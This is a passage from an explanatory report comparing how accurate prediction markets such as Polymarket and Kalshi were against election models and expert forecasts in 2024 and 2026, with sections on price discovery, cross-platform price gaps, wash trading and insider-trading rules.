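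| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.053 | 0.094 | – | 0.192 |

The Betfair exchange and a group of British bookmakers scored 0.176 and 0.179 on the presidency, between Polymarket and Kalshi.

PredictIt, the most accurate platform in Clinton and Huang's ranking, comes last among the markets here. It did slightly worse than Kalshi in the two battleground states it listed, Georgia and Wisconsin (0.193 against 0.182), and about as well in two Senate races. So the same election supports opposite conclusions about position caps, depending on whether the platforms are compared on the same questions.

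Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket was consistently more accurate. Polymarket was more accurate on the presidency and the battleground states, the two tied on the Senate races, and Kalshi was slightly more accurate on the governor races. In the 16 House districts that both listed, Kalshi scored 0.223 and Polymarket 0.229.

The House districts are the one group in which a model clearly beat both exchanges. Kalshi opened these contracts six days before the election, and all 24 together drew $236,000, compared with $10 million on the Senate races. Its prices scored 0.241, barely better than pricing every contract at 50 cents. FiveThirtyEight also did better on the contract about which party would control the House, scoring 0.233 against 0.261 for Polymarket and 0.264 for Kalshi. Crane and Strumpf blame the lack of money, though they concede that the sample is too small to rule out one bad week as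 the explanation.

### One winner again

The presidential column covers a single event, so it is weaker evidence for the markets than it appears. On one event, the forecaster who gave the actual outcome the highest probability gets the best score. The last column below shows roughly what each forecaster would have scored with the same forecasts if Harris had won.

| | Average chance for Trump | Score | Score if Harris had won |
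|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 59.5% | 0.166 | 0.36 |
| Kalshi | 57% | 0.185 | 0.33 |
| PredictIt | 53% | 0.219 | 0.28 |
| Silver Bulletin | 51% | 0.241 | 0.26 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 50% | 0.252 | 0.25 |

If Trump had lost, the accuracy ranking would have been exactly reversed. Even if his true chance of winning was 57%, a forecast of 50% would score only 0.005 worse on average. The gap between Kalshi and FiveThirtyEight was 0.067, so most of it came from how the election turned out. The battleground states have the same problem, because Trump won all seven. The Senate and governor races are a better test because each party won some, and the differences there are small.

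Saiegh's *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* argues that the markets overestimated Trump's chances and that forecasts derived from options on the S&P 500 share index did better, but one election can't settle whether that is right.

Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025), in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, object to daily Brier scores for a different reason. If a design flaw makes a model drift toward the eventual winner and then predictably drift back, the flaw improves its score. Crane and Strumpf describe what looks like an example. After the Democratic convention in August 2024, Silver Bulletin's estimate of Trump's chance rose for two weeks and then fell back, which no other forecast did. Its author, Nate Silver, traced this to an adjustment for an expected temporary bounce in Harris's polls. Because Trump won, the temporary rise improved the model's score.

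Sethi and colleagues instead asked whether a trader who trusted a model's forecasts could have made money by betting against the market. They compared three models with Polymarket from early August to election day. They chose Polymarket because no other venue listed a broad range of election contracts for the whole period. No model beat the market on who would win the presidency, but some beat it convincingly in less visible races.

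Crane and Strumpf ran a simple version of the test against Kalshi, in which a trader bought one contract per day on whichever side a forecast favored. A trader who followed FiveThirtyEight lost 92 cents per dollar staked on the presidency, but earned 5 cents on the Senate races and 58 cents on the House districts. A trader who followed Polymarket earned 73 cents per dollar on the presidency, which is the return on buying Trump at Kalshi's lower price.

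Andrew Gelman, a statistician who helped build The Economist's model, points out that the daily prices amount to a sample of one because they all concern a single national election. He expects markets to do better with one-off news, such as Biden's withdrawal, and models to do better at routine updates after a new poll.

### The 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, were a second national test of the markets' accuracy. Some of the scores come from the markets' competitors, including G. Elliott Morris, who ran FiveThirtyEight's model in 2024 and now publishes a forecast called FiftyPlusOne.

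On election eve Polymarket gave Democrats a 94.5% chance of winning the House and Kalshi gave them 94%, according to Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*. For the Senate the figures were 76% and 75.5%. The House gap was slightly wider over the whole campaign, when Polymarket averaged 87% and Kalshi 84%. Polymarket's prices favored the winning side slightly more than Kalshi's did in both 2024, when Republicans won, and 2026, when Democrats won. That could mean its prices were better, but if the direction of the difference were random, there would still be a one in four chance of this happening in both elections.

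The models did better relative to the markets than they had in 2024. Morris's model gave Democrats a 98% chance of winning the House and a 79% chance of winning the Senate, and Silver's gave them 96% and 82%. In both years the markets gave Republicans a better chance than either forecaster did. That looked like foresight in 2024, but by 2026 it looked more like caution. The Economist's model, which gave each party an even chance of controlling the Senate, was not ahead of the markets.

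A *New York Times* analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that the markets did no better than the election forecasts for most of the campaign but did better near election day, as polls went stale. Scores from the day before the vote only partly support this. *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (McClure, 2026) compared Polymarket with Silver's model in 415 House districts on that day. Polymarket scored 0.0249 and the model 0.0285, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors, and the two scores were almost the same in 289 of the districts.

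Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports the opposite for the Senate. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people with strong records, scored its forecasters at 0.086 and Polymarket at 0.101 across 16 races. Alaska was still undecided, but either result there would have left the order unchanged. Most of the gap came from a few races in which the forecasters were more confident about the Democrat, such as Ohio, where they gave 85% and Polymarket 74%. A national swing toward Democrats improves the scores of such forecasts in every race at once.

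### Which platform moves first

Two platforms can have equally accurate prices even if one is copying the other. *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) investigates which platforms copied which, using Trump's chance of winning in 2024, measured every five minutes on three exchanges (Polymarket, Kalshi and Betfair) and six bookmakers.

Suppose Polymarket and Kalshi both price Trump at 55 cents, and Polymarket jumps to 58. If Kalshi follows, the jump counts as information that reached Polymarket first. If Polymarket falls back to 55, the jump was noise. A venue's information share is the estimated fraction of the lasting, shared movement in prices that began as a surprise move on that venue. The shares add up to 100%.

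| | January–November 2024, six venues | October 4–November 5, nine venues |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 48% | 44% |
| Kalshi | not yet listed | 41% |
| Betfair | 37% | 6% |
| Largest bookmaker | 11% | 5% |

Taken at face value, the estimates show Kalshi, the regulated exchange, contributing nearly as much information as offshore Polymarket within a month of opening its election markets. Aktuğ and Torul suggest that Kalshi may have given informed Americans a legal place to trade. But the estimates are extremely imprecise. For the final month, the 90% margin of error runs from 1% to 65% for Polymarket and from 1% to 42% for Kalshi. Kalshi also opened these markets just as the campaign was reaching its busiest weeks, so its share might have been high that month regardless of its legal status.

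The method is also easy to fool. Everygame, a bookmaker that changed its odds in only 0.1% of the five-minute intervals, at first received a share of 21%. Its odds stood still for hours and then jumped to catch up, and the jumps looked like big discoveries. Aktuğ and Torul removed it from their main analysis. (It was part of the nine-venue analysis, where its share was the largest of any bookmaker's.)

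The researchers found that Polymarket's prices led at five-minute intervals and Betfair's at hourly ones. They attribute this to Polymarket's pricing formula, which adjusts the price instantly, whereas people have to post offers on Betfair. But *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) reports that Polymarket replaced its formula with an order book after 2022. A likelier reason seems to be that Polymarket's customers traded around the clock. When a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump on a Saturday evening in July 2024, Polymarket's price moved at once, while the bookmakers' odds did not change until staff updated them.

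When one platform's price moves before another's, that doesn't show the move was correct. If one rich trader pushes up Polymarket's price and others then raise Kalshi's to match, Polymarket counts as the leader whether or not the trader had any information.

### One event at two prices

If platforms copied each other's prices perfectly, their prices would be the same and there would be no difference in accuracy to compare. Gebele and Matthes used a language model, with human checks, to match markets on the same event across ten platforms. Their data covered about 102,000 non-sports events from 2018 to August 2025, of which only about 6% appeared on more than one platform. Prices for these shared events were typically 2 to 4 percentage points away from the level at which nobody could profit from the difference after trading costs, even in the busiest markets.

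Some of these gaps arise because the contracts differ slightly. For a market on New York's highest temperature, Kalshi used the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used the one at LaGuardia Airport. In the 2024 presidential race, Polymarket paid when news organizations called the winner, while Kalshi paid based on who was inaugurated in January.

Gebele and Matthes estimate that the gap between the two presidential contracts averaged about 3 cents, with periods at 7. They treat it as a riskless profit that nobody collected, but the trade carried a small risk. Polymarket usually priced Trump higher, by an average of 2.4 points in the final month according to Crane and Strumpf, so the profitable trade was to buy Trump on Kalshi and bet against him on Polymarket. If he had won the election and died before the inauguration, both bets would have lost. An average American man of 78 has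 roughly a 1% chance of dying in those eleven weeks, so the difference in the contracts' wording justifies some of the gap but less than half.

The delay before payout explains more of the price gap between the platforms. A trader who paid 97.6 cents in mid-October for a dollar in late January earned 2.5%, or about 9% a year. That is more than a savings account would have earned, but the trade required accounts on both platforms, and Polymarket's offshore exchange was closed to Americans.

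Gebele and Matthes conclude that an event has no single market probability, because each platform pools only its own customers' information. For someone who reads the price as a forecast, a gap of 2 or 3 points between platforms indicates roughly how precise that forecast is.

### Kalshi's economic markets

Most of the comparisons cover politics, where Kalshi's prices have been least reliable. Its markets on inflation and unemployment do much better. Anthony Diercks, Jared Dean Katz and Jonathan Wright studied them in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (2026), also released as a Federal Reserve Board working paper. According to Fortune, they found that Kalshi's errors were "almost the same" as those of the Bloomberg consensus, the usual survey of professional forecasters.

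In its own study, Kalshi reports that its average error from February 2023 to mid-2025 was 40.1% smaller than the consensus forecast's, with the biggest advantage when inflation was unexpected. Kalshi has an obvious interest in that result, and a few surprising months can dominate an average over so short a period. The finding that Kalshi and the consensus are about equally accurate is safer to rely on.

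A tie with the consensus still suggests that casual bettors don't pull these prices away from expert opinion. It is weaker evidence about the traders' own knowledge, because they can read the survey before they bet. The market's advantage may be that it has a price for each possible outcome, which shows how uncertain traders are as well as what they expect. Katz told Fortune that this was very useful to forecasters.

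Neither study covers Polymarket, so they can't show which platform forecasts the economy better.

### Why volume is a poor guide

Researchers often use trading volume as a sign of how much money and information a market has attracted. By that standard Polymarket should be far ahead of Kalshi, since Le's data contain 79.8 billion contracts traded on Polymarket and 16.8 billion on Kalshi, in a similar number of markets.

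Some of that trading is wash trading, in which one person controls both sides of a trade, or several people trade back and forth, to make a market look busy or to qualify for rewards. For example, someone with two wallets could pass 10,000 contracts between them 20 times at 50 cents each, adding $100,000 to the reported volume. On an exchange without fees, this would cost nothing, and the trader would end up with the same contracts as before. On Kalshi, it would cost $3,500 at the usual taker fee, and both accounts would need a verified name.

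*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues at Columbia University, 2025) estimates that about a quarter of Polymarket's trading over three years was artificial. Its method uses the network of trades between wallets, which can reveal groups that trade mainly with one another. Outsiders can't run the same check on Kalshi because its public data is anonymous.

Wash trades carry no information, so they distort several of the measures used to compare platforms. If skilled traders account for $20 of every $100 of reported trading and $25 of the $100 is fake, their share of real trading is 27%. A calibration study that counts every trade gives fake trades the same weight as real ones. Clinton and Huang find that busier markets are no more accurate than quiet ones of the same type, and part of the reason may be that wash trades inflate the volume of some of the busy ones.

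Honest trading is also hard to compare because there is no standard way to count it. Crane and Strumpf report $168 million of purchases in Kalshi's two main presidential contracts up to election day. Gebele and Matthes put the volume of Kalshi's presidential market at more than $1 billion. The two figures probably differ in the dates they cover and in whether a 57-cent contract counts as 57 cents or a dollar.

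### Why nobody has isolated the effect of the insider rule

In the fall of 2024 Kalshi banned insider trading and Polymarket's offshore exchange had no explicit ban, but the platforms also differed in other ways, each of which could affect accuracy even if no insiders traded. The comparisons above therefore do not isolate the effect of the ban.

| Difference | In 2024 | Possible effect on measured accuracy |
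|---|---|---|
| Questions | More niche markets on Polymarket and Kalshi than on PredictIt | Harder questions lower the score |
| Position caps | $850 on PredictIt, none on Polymarket | A cap keeps out large mistakes and large amounts of information |
| Fees | 10% of profits on PredictIt, none on the presidential markets of Kalshi and Polymarket | Fees protect small errors from correction |
| Customers | Mostly American on Kalshi, officially none on Polymarket | Different opinions and different budgets |
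| Wording | Inauguration on Kalshi, news calls on Polymarket | Correct prices differ |
| Smallest price step | 1 cent on Kalshi, 0.1 cent on Polymarket | Rounding distorts the cheapest contracts |

Comparing only identical events removes the first difference but leaves a small, unrepresentative sample. Gebele and Matthes found an equivalent elsewhere for only about 8% of Polymarket's markets and 2% of Kalshi's. The shared events are mostly prominent and long-running, like elections, where few people can know the outcome in advance. A ban on insiders should matter most for contracts on events like a military raid or a product launch, which are less likely to have an equivalent on another platform.

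The effect is also likely to be small compared with luck. Suppose a rule makes one platform's prices wrong by 3 points on close questions while the other's are exactly right. Their Brier scores would differ by an average of 0.03², or 0.0009. On a single 50-50 event, the difference varies by about 0.03 in either direction depending on the outcome. A researcher would need around 4,400 independent events before the average difference reached two standard errors. Gebele and Matthes found only 1,501 groups of equivalent markets across all ten platforms in more than seven years, and many of those depended on the same election.

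Studying one platform before and after a rule change would hold most of these differences constant. Polymarket published its explicit ban in March 2026, so researchers could compare contracts whose outcomes insiders might know in advance with contracts whose outcomes nobody could know, before and after that date. If the ban removed useful information, the first group should have become less accurate relative to the second. But the US-Israeli strike on Iran came weeks before the ban, and the arrest of Van Dyke came weeks after it. Insiders may have reacted more to the arrest than to the rule, and newcomers drawn in by the news may have changed the mix of bettors. The ban may also have had little effect on people whose wallets aren't linked to their names.

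Polymarket's two exchanges offer another possible test of whether a ban on insider trading works better when the exchange knows its customers' names. Both now ban insider trading, but only the American one checks customers' identities. If the two list the same contracts with the same wording, researchers could compare how early their prices move before an announcement. However, the exchanges would still have different customers, fees and amounts of money, which could also affect when prices move.
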